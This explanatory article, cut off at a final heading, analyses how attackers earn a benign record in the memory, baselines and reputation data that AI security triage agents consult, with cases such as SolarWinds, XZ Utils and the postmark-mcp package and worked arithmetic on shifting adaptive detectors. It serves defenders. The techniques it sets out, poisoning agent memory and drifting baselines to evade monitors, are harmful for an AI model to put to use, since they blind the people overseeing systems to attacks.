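# How attackers build a harmless record in the memory of AI security agents before they attack

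## What does a security agent remember, and how can an outsider shape it?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for signs of attack. Every day it reviews alerts, which are notices that detection software raises when an event fits a suspicious pattern, such as a large number of files being copied in the middle of the night. Employees also raise alerts when they report emails that look like phishing (attempts to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file). Microsoft estimates that 90 percent of reported emails are harmless and that an analyst may need up to 30 minutes to confirm that one is, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*.

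Triage is the first sorting of alerts into those to close and those to escalate. The recorded outcome is the alert's disposition. An alert is a false positive if the detection rule misfired, benign if the event was real but harmless, and malicious if it was an attack. Microsoft Defender, a suite of detection products, groups related alerts into a single incident and gives each incident a priority score from 0 to 100 so that analysts know which to review first.

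A security agent is a language-model system that investigates alerts and gives or proposes a verdict. Microsoft has published detailed documentation for one, the Security Alert Triage Agent, which originally handled only phishing reports. It starts automatically when a supported alert arrives, examines the evidence and records a verdict with its reasoning. The incident stays open for an analyst if the verdict is "true positive", but the agent closes the alert if the verdict is "false positive". Mislabeling a false alarm as an attack therefore wastes some of an analyst's time. Mislabeling an attack as a false alarm is much more serious, because the alert leaves the queue and nobody has to look at it again.

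SOCs have reasons to accept that risk. Microsoft cites randomised controlled studies in which security professionals using the phishing agent worked up to 78% faster, gave 77% more accurate verdicts and found 6.5 times as many malicious emails. Attackers have also sped up. In November, Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign that grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 and finished in 85 minutes. A comparable campaign a year earlier took about fourteen days.

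Agents are doing a growing share of security work. At the 2026 RSA security conference, Microsoft extended its triage agent to alerts about identities and cloud systems (Microsoft, 2026). In November, a larger Microsoft system called Perception became generally available, with four agents for defenders, or the "blue team" (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*). Perception's triage agent takes on about 80% of Defender alerts, according to Antipov (2026) in *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит*. Microsoft promises human approval for "high-impact actions" in Perception but doesn't define the term on its product page, which has no information about memory or feedback. The older triage agent is therefore a better example of how a stored lesson comes to affect a verdict.

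### Why the past matters to a verdict

Many alerts are ambiguous on their own. A nightly copy of files to an outside server may be a backup or a theft, and the network traffic can look the same either way. An experienced analyst decides by checking whether the account has done this before, who owns the server, and what the team decided last time. An agent without this context would have to escalate nearly every alert. Agent memory, in the broad sense, is anything stored from earlier work that the agent reads when it judges a new alert.

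In a hypothetical case, an attacker has stolen the password of a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. At night, the attacker uses the account to copy files to a web domain registered years earlier, with an administration tool that the company's staff use every day. The first files are worthless, such as old installers and public brochures. An alert fires, and someone checks, finds that nothing sensitive has left, and closes the alert. After weeks of this, the attacker uses the same tool at the same hour to copy the customer database to the same domain.

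Those quiet weeks are the build-up period. By the last night, up to four kinds of stored records could affect the agent's verdict: lessons that analysts have approved, closed cases, behavioural baselines and outside reputation scores. They differ in how much human judgement is applied to the attacker's conduct before it enters the record.

### Lessons that analysts approve

Microsoft's triage agent has the most guarded kind of memory. If an analyst disagrees with the agent's classification of a reported email as phishing, they can change it and type a reason. By default, the comment goes to a feedback page for audit, and the agent does not use it. For the agent to learn from the comment, the analyst has to select an option to teach the agent and then ask for an evaluation. The agent then rewrites the comment as a lesson and displays it so the analyst can check that it matches what they meant.

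A safety check, which Microsoft calls basic, runs at the same point and tests whether the feedback is relevant and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback on a similar email. If it conflicts, the analyst can reword the comment or get an administrator to reject the older lesson. Once the analyst saves the result, the lesson enters the agent's memory. The agent then uses it as supporting evidence when classifying later emails with matching characteristics.

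The preview and the conflict notice are both improvements. In the agents' early public preview, Microsoft warned users that they would get no summary of how the agent had interpreted their feedback, and told them to check old feedback for contradictions themselves.

To give the agent feedback, an analyst needs at least the agent's own permissions. For email, these cover reading basic security data, message content and metadata, and managing alerts. Rejecting feedback requires a higher role, Security Administrator in Entra ID (Microsoft's identity service), and administrators can handle entries only one at a time, so feedback is easier to add than to remove. According to Microsoft's *Manage Security Copilot agents*, an agent factors feedback into every later run until someone removes it.

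However, analysts can give feedback only on email and collaboration alerts, only once per alert, and only to teach the agent whether something is phishing or not malicious. The agent also triages certain cloud alerts and three identity alerts, including password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts), but analysts cannot teach it about those. The service account's nightly copies therefore could not currently produce a lesson in this memory. Microsoft expects the agent to support more alerts but has not promised to expand feedback.

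Microsoft's statements disagree about whether a different agent, which triages alerts about possible misconduct by insiders, remembers analysts' feedback. According to *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent*, analysts' corrections carry over to later alerts about the same user under the same policy. Such a memory would concern a particular account, making it much closer to the invented case. But in *Data security alert triage agent generally available*, a notice from late 2025, Microsoft told customers that it receives such feedback itself and does not use it for agent memory. The two documents may describe different releases.

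To protect the lesson memory from "poisoning by a malicious or unintentionally mistaken update", Microsoft lets the customer's administrator decide who may give feedback and view, edit or delete what the memory holds. These controls deal with unauthorised authors and mistaken entries, but they do little about a correct entry by an authorised author. Microsoft's own example of good feedback is such an entry. In it, an analyst writes that emails from hrtools.com come from the company's training vendor, so the agent should not flag them as phishing unless the link leads to malware.

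Even if the statement is true and the lesson saves the team hours, an attacker could later take over the vendor's mail system, and the lesson would then count in favour of every message the attacker sends from that domain. The exception for malware would not catch a fake sign-in page, which steals passwords without using malware. Outsiders cannot write to this memory directly, but their good conduct can give an analyst an honest reason to do so.

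### Records with fewer gatekeepers

Closed cases need no act of teaching. Whoever closes an alert adds to the case history, and a later investigation may treat the closure as precedent. The worked example in Google Cloud's *Use the Alert Response Recommender*, the guide to an experimental tool in Google's security platform, is uncomfortably close to the invented case. A high-priority alert named "DATA EXFILTRATION" comes in. The tool, a language model that reads similar closed alerts, recommends no manual action by the analyst and proposes closing the alert as "Maintenance". Its grounds are that earlier alerts from the same rule, involving identical entities, ended that way, with "Lab Test" as the root cause. (It mentions one exception, closed as "NotMalicious", which does not appear in its own list of five similar alerts.)

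The advice in the example is right for the test data it uses, but the printed output includes nothing about what left the network this time. The recommendation to close the alert is based only on its resemblance to earlier alerts and on how people or programs handled those. Google requires only one similar closed alert to make a recommendation, though it cautions that recommendations are weaker when there is little history. The comments in the example also show that alerts were closed through a software interface, so a precedent may not reflect anyone's considered judgement. An agent that both closes alerts and consults closed alerts creates precedents for its own later decisions.

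Intezer, a security company, deliberately removed the teaching step. According to MSSP Alert's *Intezer’s Org Brain brings continuous learning to the SOC*, its memory system, Org Brain, saves what it has learned after every investigation. One part of the memory holds procedure, such as why analysts close a known harmless detection, and the other holds facts about the organisation, such as how a user normally logs in. Chief executive Itai Tevet warns that "bad data compounds fast". To limit this, Intezer uses a second model to review the investigating agent's work, along with checks that look for contradictions and hold back weakly supported conclusions. Analysts can inspect and override what the system has learned, but they may not do so often, since Intezer says fewer than 2% of alerts need human review and hopes to halve that share. It has not yet published validated results on accuracy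 or missed threats.

A fact like "how a user normally logs in" is close to a baseline, the third kind of stored past. A baseline is a learned statistical description of what is normal for an account, device or network, such as its usual hours, destinations and volumes. Software computes it from activity, so anyone who can act through an account contributes to that account's baseline by using it. In the invented case, each nightly copy makes 2 a.m. transfers to that domain a little more normal. A separate body of experimental research examines how far slow change can shift a baseline.

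Baselines can also influence what a defence leaves alone. Vulnerability shielding, a Defender feature that temporarily protects unpatched systems, uses baseline activity to learn who and what typically connects. Microsoft designed it to block an exploit's route while preserving established business traffic where possible. This is sensible, because administrators would soon switch off a defence that blocked essential systems such as payroll. But it also gives intruders a reason to make their connections part of the baseline before doing anything else.

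Reputation comes from outside the organisation, from security companies and threat-intelligence providers that label domains, files and senders by what they have seen of them elsewhere. Microsoft's triage agent automatically switches on a plugin for Microsoft's threat intelligence, and Defender's new investigation pages show Microsoft's own research beside third-party feeds and the customer's notes. An outsider can shape this record without going near the target, for instance by registering a domain years ahead and leaving it nearly idle until its age improves its reputation. The SOC can give the resulting score less weight, but it cannot inspect the behaviour that produced it.

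These records are less independent than they look. On the last night of the invented case, an agent might find that earlier alerts about the account were closed as harmless, that the hour and volume fit the baseline, and that the domain has a clean past. All three findings result from one person's behaviour, though an agent could easily count them as separate evidence that the activity is harmless.

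### False memories and earned histories

Most people think of an attack on an agent's memory as planting a false memory, a stored statement that is untrue. For example, an attacker might falsely write in a ticket that the security team has approved all transfers to a certain domain. Defenders can check the entry's provenance, meaning who or what produced it, and compare it with the actual approvals. If the entry arrived as a hidden instruction in an email, software may catch it on the way in. Microsoft added detection for hidden instructions to AI systems in inbound email in the summer of 2026.

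These methods find nothing wrong in an earned benign history. Its entries might record that the service account copied forty files to a particular domain at 2 a.m., and that an analyst examined them and found nothing sensitive. Every entry is accurate and comes from the company's own sensors and staff, and a log of file copies contains no hidden instruction. Searching for contradictions is even less useful, because each quiet night agrees with the one before, and a system that weighs new conclusions against old ones has more support for "harmless" every morning. The error occurs only when the agent or the analyst concludes from those nights that the next one will be harmless too.

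Past behavior is usually a sound guide to future behavior. A real maintenance job behaves tomorrow as it did yesterday because the same script runs. But an attacker behaves harmlessly only to build a harmless record, and stops doing so once the record has served its purpose.

A made-up example shows how much a clean record can lower the estimated risk. In it, 1,000 service accounts have just begun copying data to an outside domain each night. Of these, 989 are doing honest work, ten are controlled by attackers who will steal something within a week, and one is controlled by an attacker prepared to wait. After six weeks, the ten hasty attackers have revealed themselves, and 1 in 990 of the accounts with clean records is dangerous, compared with 11 in 1,000 at the start. The clean history has cut the risk by a factor of about eleven. More clean weeks would not cut it further while the patient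 attacker waits, because that attacker and an honest job produce the same record, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is one.

The stolen account complicates the distinction. "No sensitive files left the network" is true of each quiet night, but "Authorised maintenance" is false from the first night because nobody authorised anything, as a call to the account's owner would reveal. An analyst in a hurry may well choose the second wording, particularly when the closing form offers "Maintenance" as a reason. The history then contains a false statement about purpose among accurate statements about events. A truth check could catch that entry, but the rest of the history would pass. If the analyst had recorded only what they saw, the entire history would pass.

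## How did attackers earn good reputations before AI agents?

Attackers were building harmless records long before language models began to triage alerts. They faced simpler defences then, such as web filters and the check that Windows runs before it opens a downloaded file. These programs had to judge domains and files that nobody had examined closely, so they relied on properties that are quick to look up. They checked age, the time since someone registered the domain or released the file; prevalence, the number of machines or networks that had encountered it; and whether it had a clean record, meaning that no security company had linked it to an attack.

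A domain's age and a program's prevalence both deserve some weight as signs of safety. According to Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, people registered nearly 85 million domains in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. By mid-May 2026, blocklists already contained 10 percent of them, and Interisle projects that the true share of malicious registrations may be closer to 20 percent. A company that blocks every new domain for a few weeks therefore avoids many malicious ones with little inconvenience. The security company Palo Alto Networks has advised its customers to block new domains for 32 days. Prevalence is useful because a million owners have had the chance to notice something wrong with a program on a million computers, while malware written for a single victim is bound to be rare.

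But an attacker can get each of these over time. A domain ages whether or not its owner is honest, as long as the owner pays the renewal fee. A harmless program spreads if people find it useful, and its record stays clean until it does something bad.

### Domains that attackers registered early

The standard example is the attack on customers of SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. Attackers hid a trojan (a harmful program inside a legitimate one) in the company's updates and sent it commands through a domain they controlled. Liu, Li and Xu (2021), in *Strategically Aged Domain Detection*, traced that domain's history for Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. The attackers registered it in 2018 and left it almost idle for two years. Heavy attack traffic began in March 2020, and requests for the domain then rose about 165-fold.

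While the domain was quiet, infected machines only sent it brief status reports, always under the same few names. Once the attack was under way, the trojan began to look up new subdomains, whose names encoded the victim's organisation and the state of its security products. The attackers' server used those names to direct victims to different control servers. Each new name required another request, which caused the surge. The surge is easy to see in hindsight, but it did not raise the alarm at the time. The campaign became public only in December 2020, nine months later, and Unit 42 built its detector afterwards.

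It is harder to say how much the domain's age helped the attackers. Liu and colleagues argue that defenders sometimes take longer to detect older domains because these have developed a benign reputation. They also give another explanation for the quiet years: well-resourced spies often break into many networks and then take their time choosing which victims to pursue. A domain used that way would be idle for long periods even if its age did not help it avoid detection.

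The researchers used passive DNS, a stored history of look-ups in the Domain Name System (DNS), to find other strategically aged domains. DNS translates website names into network addresses. The detector ranks domains by their look-up traffic in a given period and treats those below the 75th percentile as dormant and the top 5 percent as highly active. The researchers assumed that an honest new service usually gains visitors gradually, so the detector flags any domain that jumps from dormant to highly active within a short time.

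In September 2021 it flagged around 26,000 domains a day. Of these, 3.8 percent were malicious, compared with 1.27 percent of newly registered domains. The share that were malicious, suspicious or unsafe for work is 22.27 percent in the study's summary and 24.8 percent in its body. The second figure is better because the separate categories add up to it. However, most of that share consists of "suspicious" domains, which include pages with too little content to classify.

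The figures are better evidence that a sudden burst of traffic is suspicious than that age is, because every domain on the detector's list had just become very busy, whereas a new registration may not have been used yet. They therefore don't show that old domains are three times as dangerous as new ones. The bar for "malicious" was also low: detection by any one of the security products on VirusTotal, a service that collects their verdicts, was enough. Even so, some 25,000 of each day's domains did not meet it, so anyone who looks for malicious aged domains this way has a serious base-rate problem.

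Unit 42 narrowed the list by looking for machine-generated subdomains like those in the SolarWinds attack, which left about two domains a day. It caught two domains that served Pegasus, a type of phone spyware. Their owners had registered them in 2019, and they received around 15 requests a day until July 2021, when traffic rose 56-fold in one day.

### How many attackers wait?

Most attackers do not wait long after registering a domain to use it. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, examined 1.52 million domains that VirusTotal first recorded between January and May 2026 and that at least five security products flagged as malicious. They classified 89.3 percent as created by attackers and the rest as legitimate domains that attackers had taken over. Among the attacker-created domains with a usable registration date, the median age when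 VirusTotal first recorded them was 60 days, and 29.9 percent were a week old or less.

This measurement largely leaves out the most patient attackers. Mashood and Nabeel could not directly tell who had created a domain, so they assumed that any domain at least three years old had started out legitimate. They classified 157,707 domains as "taken over" by that rule alone. They acknowledge that attackers may have registered some of these and deliberately let them age. The SolarWinds domain was less than three years old when the attack became public, so it would only just have counted as created by an attacker.

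A tenth of the attackers' domains, roughly 116,000, were more than 403 days old, so even below the three-year line a sizeable minority were not new. The study's list of bulk registrations includes three batches from January and February 2025, with 5,403 domains in total. VirusTotal first recorded these domains in 2026, when they were roughly 11 to 17 months old. Someone may have kept them unused until then, but they may also have been active for months before VirusTotal recorded them.

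An earlier study, Unit 42's *Detecting Emerging Network Threats From Newly Observed Domains* (2022), avoided that ambiguity by measuring when domains first carried traffic. Suspected malicious domains did so an average of 5.57 days after registration, though 152 of them took more than a year. The two studies timed different events, so the difference between 5.57 and 60 days doesn't show that attackers have become more patient.

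Attackers can also benefit from a short wait. Gurucul's *Strategically Aged Domains Used in TDS for Investment and Job Scams* (March 2025) relayed a warning about more than 80,000 domains that led visitors to fake investments and jobs. The operators left each domain dormant for at least a month before using it. That is close to the 32-day block that Palo Alto Networks recommended, although nobody has shown that the operators chose the wait for that reason.

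An attacker who does not want to wait can buy a domain that someone else has aged. When an owner stops paying for a domain, it eventually becomes available again, and specialised services compete to register it the moment it does. Infoblox, a company that works on DNS security, counted about 65,000 such re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations. The name may keep its old reputation with security products, along with links from other websites. It may also keep receiving email, and SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable* points out that a new owner can sometimes use that email to reset the old owner's passwords. (SIDN runs the Dutch .nl domain.)

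An attacker can inherit the trust placed in a domain years after its owner lets it expire. One marketing company let a domain expire after a larger firm acquired it, but major media websites kept loading content from that domain for years. In February 2026 an attacker registered the domain and began sending the websites' visitors to malware. Another group has spent an estimated $7 million or more on expired domains, according to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, though that figure is an extrapolation.

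Many buyers are honest. Investors buy old domains to resell them, and security researchers buy them to keep them away from criminals. Infoblox tried to find out what happened to the domains it counted, but the available records often didn't show it. Its count also leaves out domains that owners sell before they expire. These sales are harder to notice because the domain usually keeps its original creation date, while a re-registered domain gets a new one that can alert a careful defender to the break in its history.

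### Files with a good label

Windows has two features that check a program's reputation. SmartScreen checks programs that a user has downloaded, and the newer Smart App Control looks up a program in a Microsoft cloud service when the program starts. If the service classifies the program as safe, Windows runs it. An unknown program needs a valid digital signature to run, which identifies its publisher.

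In 2024, *Dismantling Smart App Control*, by the software company Elastic, described several weaknesses in this arrangement, including one it called reputation seeding. An attacker introduces a program that appears harmless, lets it earn a good reputation, and keeps it for later. The program may contain a flaw that the attacker knows about, or harmful code that stays inactive until a certain date. In what Elastic calls reputation hijacking, the attacker instead misuses a trusted program that somebody else wrote.

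In Elastic's test, Smart App Control gave a file a good label after only about two hours. SmartScreen appeared to require that a program be more widespread before trusting it. The test shows only that the weakness existed. Dark Reading's *Attackers Use Multiple Techniques to Bypass Reputation-Based Security* reported that Elastic had found attackers using seeding, but Elastic's own account describes a demonstration by its researchers and names no real attack that relied on it.

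The figure may also be out of date, because Microsoft can change the thresholds of a cloud service at any time. Defenders now have a new way to check software that already has a good reputation. In a 2026 post for Elastic, Joe Desimone, who wrote the seeding study, described how the company caught a compromise of widely used software. Desimone had spent an afternoon building a tool that used an AI model to read the differences between one version of a program and the next. The old version's reputation does not help the new version pass that kind of check.

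### The XZ Utils maintainer

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and many Linux systems include its code. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct how an attacker took over much of Collin's role.

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect. From April 2022, other accounts began complaining that the project was too slow and pressing Collin to hand it over. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that health problems had left less time for it. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer". By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and on 18 March 2023 Jia Tan published a first release, version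 5.4.2.

Jia Tan added a backdoor disguised as test data on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, and released it in version 5.6.0 the next day. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on certain Linux servers without logging in. Debian, a major Linux distribution, added the release to its development branch within two days. Jia Tan published a second backdoored version, 5.6.1, on 9 March.

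Checking who had made the releases would not have helped, because their provenance was accurate. Collin confirmed in a statement on the project's website, Tukaani, that Jia Tan had created and signed both, and Jia Tan was by then an authorised maintainer.

Andres Freund, a programmer who said he had no expertise in security research, found the backdoor after noticing that logins over SSH, the usual way to reach a remote server, were taking too much processor time. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. A tool that checks how programs use memory was also reporting errors. Freund (2024) published the explanation in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March, five weeks after the first bad release. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted either bad release.

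The build-up period included more than harmless patches. The accounts that pressured Collin appear almost nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes. If so, the attacker combined a real record of harmless work with false claims about what users wanted. A few of the later changes also prepared for the backdoor. In June 2023, another otherwise unknown account contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later depended on. Cox allows that the change could have been innocent by itself, and a reviewer who saw only that change would have had little reason to reject it.

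### The postmark-mcp package

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools, and a program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. In September 2025, npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, contained an MCP server called postmark-mcp. It let an assistant send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Somebody other than Postmark had copied the company's official code and uploaded it under the same name.

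Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), gives the same version number.

The harmless versions of the package lasted about two days. Snyk, another security company, dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Accounts of the case usually describe a patient attacker, which does not fit these dates very well. Postmark's statement described an attacker who "built trust over 15 versions", and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) presents the package as an example of establishing trust over time. Koi wrote that the tool had become part of developers' daily work,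 which seems unlikely in two days.

Users probably trusted the package for other reasons. It had Postmark's name and working code, and its publisher had 31 other packages and a public profile full of legitimate projects. The publisher's history may well have taken years to build, but the package's did not. Its high version number made it look mature but took almost no effort to produce.

Koi's software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package had started behaving differently. The publisher then deleted it from npm by 25 September, but this did not protect people who had already installed it. The Hacker News reported 1,643 total downloads. Anyone whose system automatically used the latest version received the extra line without doing anything.

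The usual name for this pattern is a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the programs connecting assistants to these servers do not warn users when a tool's definition changes. Such a warning might not have been enough here, because a definition describes what a tool does and what information it needs, and an attacker can change the tool's code without changing the definition.

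| Case | What the attacker earned | Build-up period | Who granted the trust | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds domain | Age and a clean record | About two years | Filters that favour older domains | Discovery of the wider campaign; analysts recognised the traffic surge later |
| Elastic's test file | A good label in Smart App Control | About two hours | A Microsoft cloud service | Nothing; the researchers published their own test |
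| XZ Utils | Authority to change and release the code | 14 months to direct access, almost 28 to the backdoor | Lasse Collin, under pressure from probable fake accounts | Slow logins and memory errors |
| postmark-mcp | A brief record of working properly, alongside Postmark's borrowed name | About two days | Developers who installed it | A change in behaviour between versions |

### Which cases carry over to a security agent?

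These cases are evidence that attackers can earn good records, but they are little evidence of how heavily an agent would rely on one, because no language model evaluated the record in any of them. They also differ in how closely they resemble an agent's work.

The domain cases are the closest match. In the invented case of the stolen service account, an agent that looks up the destination of the nightly copies would find an old domain with a clean record, as the attacker intended. The history of look-ups would be more informative, but Unit 42's method relies on a large jump in traffic. One company's nightly copies would barely show up in worldwide DNS data, so the method might never flag a domain kept for a single victim. Knowing when the domain last changed hands would help, but Infoblox found that this is often hard to establish, particularly when a privacy service hides the owner's name.

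File reputation carries over to AI security agents, but an agent that receives the label "known good" usually cannot tell how much experience the label is based on. Two hours on one machine and ten years on millions of machines may produce the same label. Older filters had this problem too, but an agent can make it worse by writing the label into a case summary, where a later reader may mistake it for a finding of the investigation.

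Alert triage has no close equivalent to the slow process of gaining Lasse Collin's trust, since a security agent does not appoint software maintainers. But the trusted status that resulted could still mislead an agent. Suppose an alert had fired in March 2024 because a server's login program was behaving oddly after an update. An agent checking the origin of the new code would have found an official release with a valid signature from a known maintainer, and it could reasonably have closed the alert. Freund found the backdoor because he kept investigating why logins were slow.

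A security agent may investigate packages like postmark-mcp and may also depend on them. In an investigation, the publisher's profile and the fifteen earlier versions would have looked reassuring, and only the dates would have shown that the whole record was two days old. If the agent used the package itself, it would probably have noticed nothing, since each email still went to its intended recipient. An organisation can reduce this risk by fixing the version of every tool its agent uses and comparing the code before accepting an update.

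## How can slow change move a learned baseline?

Most software that learns a baseline keeps updating it after installation, because backups grow, staff change jobs, and a fixed baseline would soon cause alarms about ordinary work. An attacker who controls an account can use these updates to shift the account's baseline gradually.

### Staying below a limit and moving it

Attackers can use slow activity to stay below a fixed alarm limit or to raise a limit that the software learns from recent traffic. If a fixed rule triggers an alarm whenever an account copies more than 150 MB in a night, an intruder can copy 140 MB every night, but even after a year of this, a 400 MB copy would still set off the alarm. If the software learns the limit, each slightly larger copy raises it, and eventually a 400 MB copy passes as normal.

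An attacker who can divide up the job only needs to stay below the limit. At 50 MB a night, stealing 300 MB of files takes six nights. Moving the limit is more useful when the harm has to come all at once, such as flooding a service with traffic to knock it offline.

In low-and-slow reconnaissance, an intruder gradually finds out which accounts, groups and servers exist. The intruder may look up only a few group memberships an hour to stay below a rule's limit. But if the software learns a normal rate of look-ups for each account, the same activity also raises that rate, whether or not the intruder intends it. A later sweep of the whole directory will then stand out less.

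Microsoft Defender for Identity, which watches for attacks on accounts, has an alert for reconnaissance of users and groups. According to Microsoft, the alert works without a learning period if an administrator sets its threshold to medium or low. Red Canary's *Why am I not seeing alerts for my Defender for Identity* says the product's learning period lasts 30 days after installation and warns that turning off the learning period can make alerts less accurate. A customer therefore has to choose between more false alarms and the risk that the software learns from an intruder who is already there.

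*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) measured how slow a change must be to go undetected against a baseline that stays fixed. For each of four simulated walking robots, a neural network predicted the next sensor readings, and monitoring software recorded the usual prediction error over 300 normal steps. Hong then falsified the robot's velocity readings by a steadily growing amount for up to 700 more steps.

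Within a narrow range of drift rates, every monitor went from almost never detecting the drift to almost always detecting it. Monitors treated anything slower as ordinary variation. The position of this range depended on the robot and on the monitor's settings, but a larger and more accurate prediction network did not change it. A security team therefore can't tell from a detector's general accuracy how slow a change must be for the detector to miss it, and has to test this on its own data.

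Hong's tests were short, however, and a steady drift keeps growing, so some of the drifts that escaped detection would probably have triggered an alarm later. Hong also found that no monitor detected a disturbance that rose and fell in a regular cycle, but the comparison with steady drift is uneven because the drift grew at every step while the cyclical disturbance stayed within a set size. In Hong's direct comparison of the two signals, the steady drift ended up about 700 times larger.

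Hong's baseline never adapted to the drift, so the robots do not quite match the popular story that the paper's title refers to, in which the frog gets used to the warming water. If the baseline had adapted, the drift could have moved the limit as well as staying below it.

### The arithmetic of a moving limit

A simplified version of the stolen service account shows how this works. The software keeps one number for the account, its mean nightly volume *m*, which starts at 100 MB. After each night it moves *m* a tenth of the way towards that night's volume *x*:

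new *m* = *m* + 0.1 × (*x* − *m*)

An alarm sounds if *x* is above *m* + 50 MB.

On the first night, the account can send 150 MB without an alarm. That is 50 MB above the mean, so the mean rises by 5 MB and the next night's limit is 155 MB. If the attacker sends exactly the limit every night, the mean and the limit both keep rising by 5 MB a night. The volume on night *d* is therefore 150 + 5(*d* − 1) MB, which reaches 400 MB on night 51, when the mean is 350 MB. On the first night, 400 MB would have been 250 MB over the limit.

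A rolling window drops the oldest night whenever it adds a new one. It can be even easier to move, because each new high night replaces a lower one. If the software uses the plain average of the last ten nights and keeps the 50 MB margin, the volume reaches 400 MB on night 30.

The result is very different if most of the data is honest. Suppose the software keeps one mean for five similar accounts and updates it with the average of their volumes. The attacker controls one account and keeps it at the limit, while the other four stay at 100 MB. In general, let the attacker supply a share *v* of the measurements, so that the average volume on a given night is

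*v*(*m* + 50) + (1 − *v*) × 100.

Write *s* for the distance the mean has moved above 100 MB. Putting the average into the update rule gives the nightly change in *s*:

0.1 × [50*v* − (1 − *v*)*s*]

The attacker's upward pull, 50*v*, is the same every night. The honest accounts' downward pull, (1 − *v*)*s*, gets stronger the further the mean has moved. The mean stops rising when the two are equal, at

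*s* = 50*v*/(1 − *v*).

If the attacker controls one account in five, *v* is 0.2 and the cap is 12.5 MB. The attacker's account then cannot send more than 162.5 MB without raising an alarm, however long the attacker waits. To reach 400 MB, the attacker would need more than five-sixths of the accounts. The cap does not depend on the learning rate of 0.1, so slower learning delays the attacker but does not change where the mean ends up.

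The cap depends on the attacker's share of the measurements, not of the megabytes, and it grows without limit as *v* approaches 1. If a baseline covers only one account and the attacker controls that account, no honest data holds the baseline back. This is true even if the account's legitimate program still sends its usual 100 MB every night, because the software records only one nightly total, which the attacker can raise to any higher figure.

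Comparing an account with its peers adds data from accounts the attacker doesn't control. IBM's *Defined Peer Group* describes one such comparison, which requires at least two groups with five or more users each. One stolen account in a group of five is a fifth of the members, as in the example, but the 12.5 MB figure does not apply here because IBM's model is not a simple mean. The comparison works less well for service accounts, since a company may have only one program that does a particular job.

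### Kloft and Laskov's bounds

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proved results of this kind for a more general detector. The detector computes the mean of its training points, which can have any number of dimensions, and flags a new point if it is further than a fixed radius *r* from the mean. The attacker knows the detector and its data, and can add points but not change existing ones. The attacker's best strategy is to place each new point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack.

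Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress as the number of radii the mean has moved in that direction. The service account is a one-dimensional case with a radius of 50 MB and a memory of *n* = 10 points, except that its alarm sounds only for high volumes. To send 400 MB without an alarm, the attacker must shift the mean by five radii.

| Detector's memory | Attacker's share of new data | Shift after *i* attack points or updates, in radii | Service account |
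|---|---|---|---|
| Everything since the start | All | At most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) | 400 MB takes more than four years |
| A fixed *n* points | All | *i*/*n* | 400 MB on night 51 |
| A fixed *n* points | *v* | Expected shift at most *v*/(1 − *v*) | At *v* = 0.2, the mean moves at most 12.5 MB |

The first result goes back to work by Nelson and Joseph in 2006. If the detector never discards old data, each new point counts for less than the one before, so the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the mean must move. Moving it by *D* radii takes at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, where *n* is the number of points the detector started with. At one point per night, moving the mean five radii would take more than 1,474 nights if the detector started with ten nights of data, and at least 147 years if it started with a year of legitimate data.

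But such a detector also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes, so Kloft and Laskov concentrated on detectors with a fixed memory. The *i*/*n* result is exact if the detector removes an average point for each one it adds, and it holds on average if the detector removes a point at random. Removing the oldest point is no safer. In simulations, the attacker also made linear progress against a rule that Kloft and Laskov had some hope for, which removes the point most similar to the new one.

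The cap in the third row limits the expected shift, so an individual run can go a little further. In full, the expected shift after *i* updates is

(1 − *c*) × *v*/(1 − *v*), where *c* = (1 − (1 − *v*)/*n*)^*i*.

As *c* shrinks towards zero, the shift approaches its cap. The proof assumes that the detector continues to accept every honest point. But if the mean moves far enough, some honest points may fall outside the accepted region. If the detector then stops learning from them, the attacker's share of the remaining data increases, and the mean can move faster.

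Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate. If it exceeds a chosen maximum, α, the operators restore a safe earlier baseline and stop the updates. The cap then becomes

(*v* + α(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − α)).

With *v* = 0.2 and a maximum false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, this is about 12.8 MB for the service account, hardly more than before. However, the remedy depends on honest activity that can trigger false alarms, and an account whose nightly totals the attacker sets may have no such activity.

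They also tested the theory on real web requests and 20 types of attack. To get an attack accepted, the attacker would have needed to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic, depending on the type. These shares are small partly because the attacks started only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. The theory predicted that one attack would need 15.2 percent, and in a simulation that attack failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16 percent. Supplying that much of a busy website's traffic could be very expensive, but someone who has stolen a service account can control all of its nightly totals from the start.

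### Junk traffic and frog-boiling

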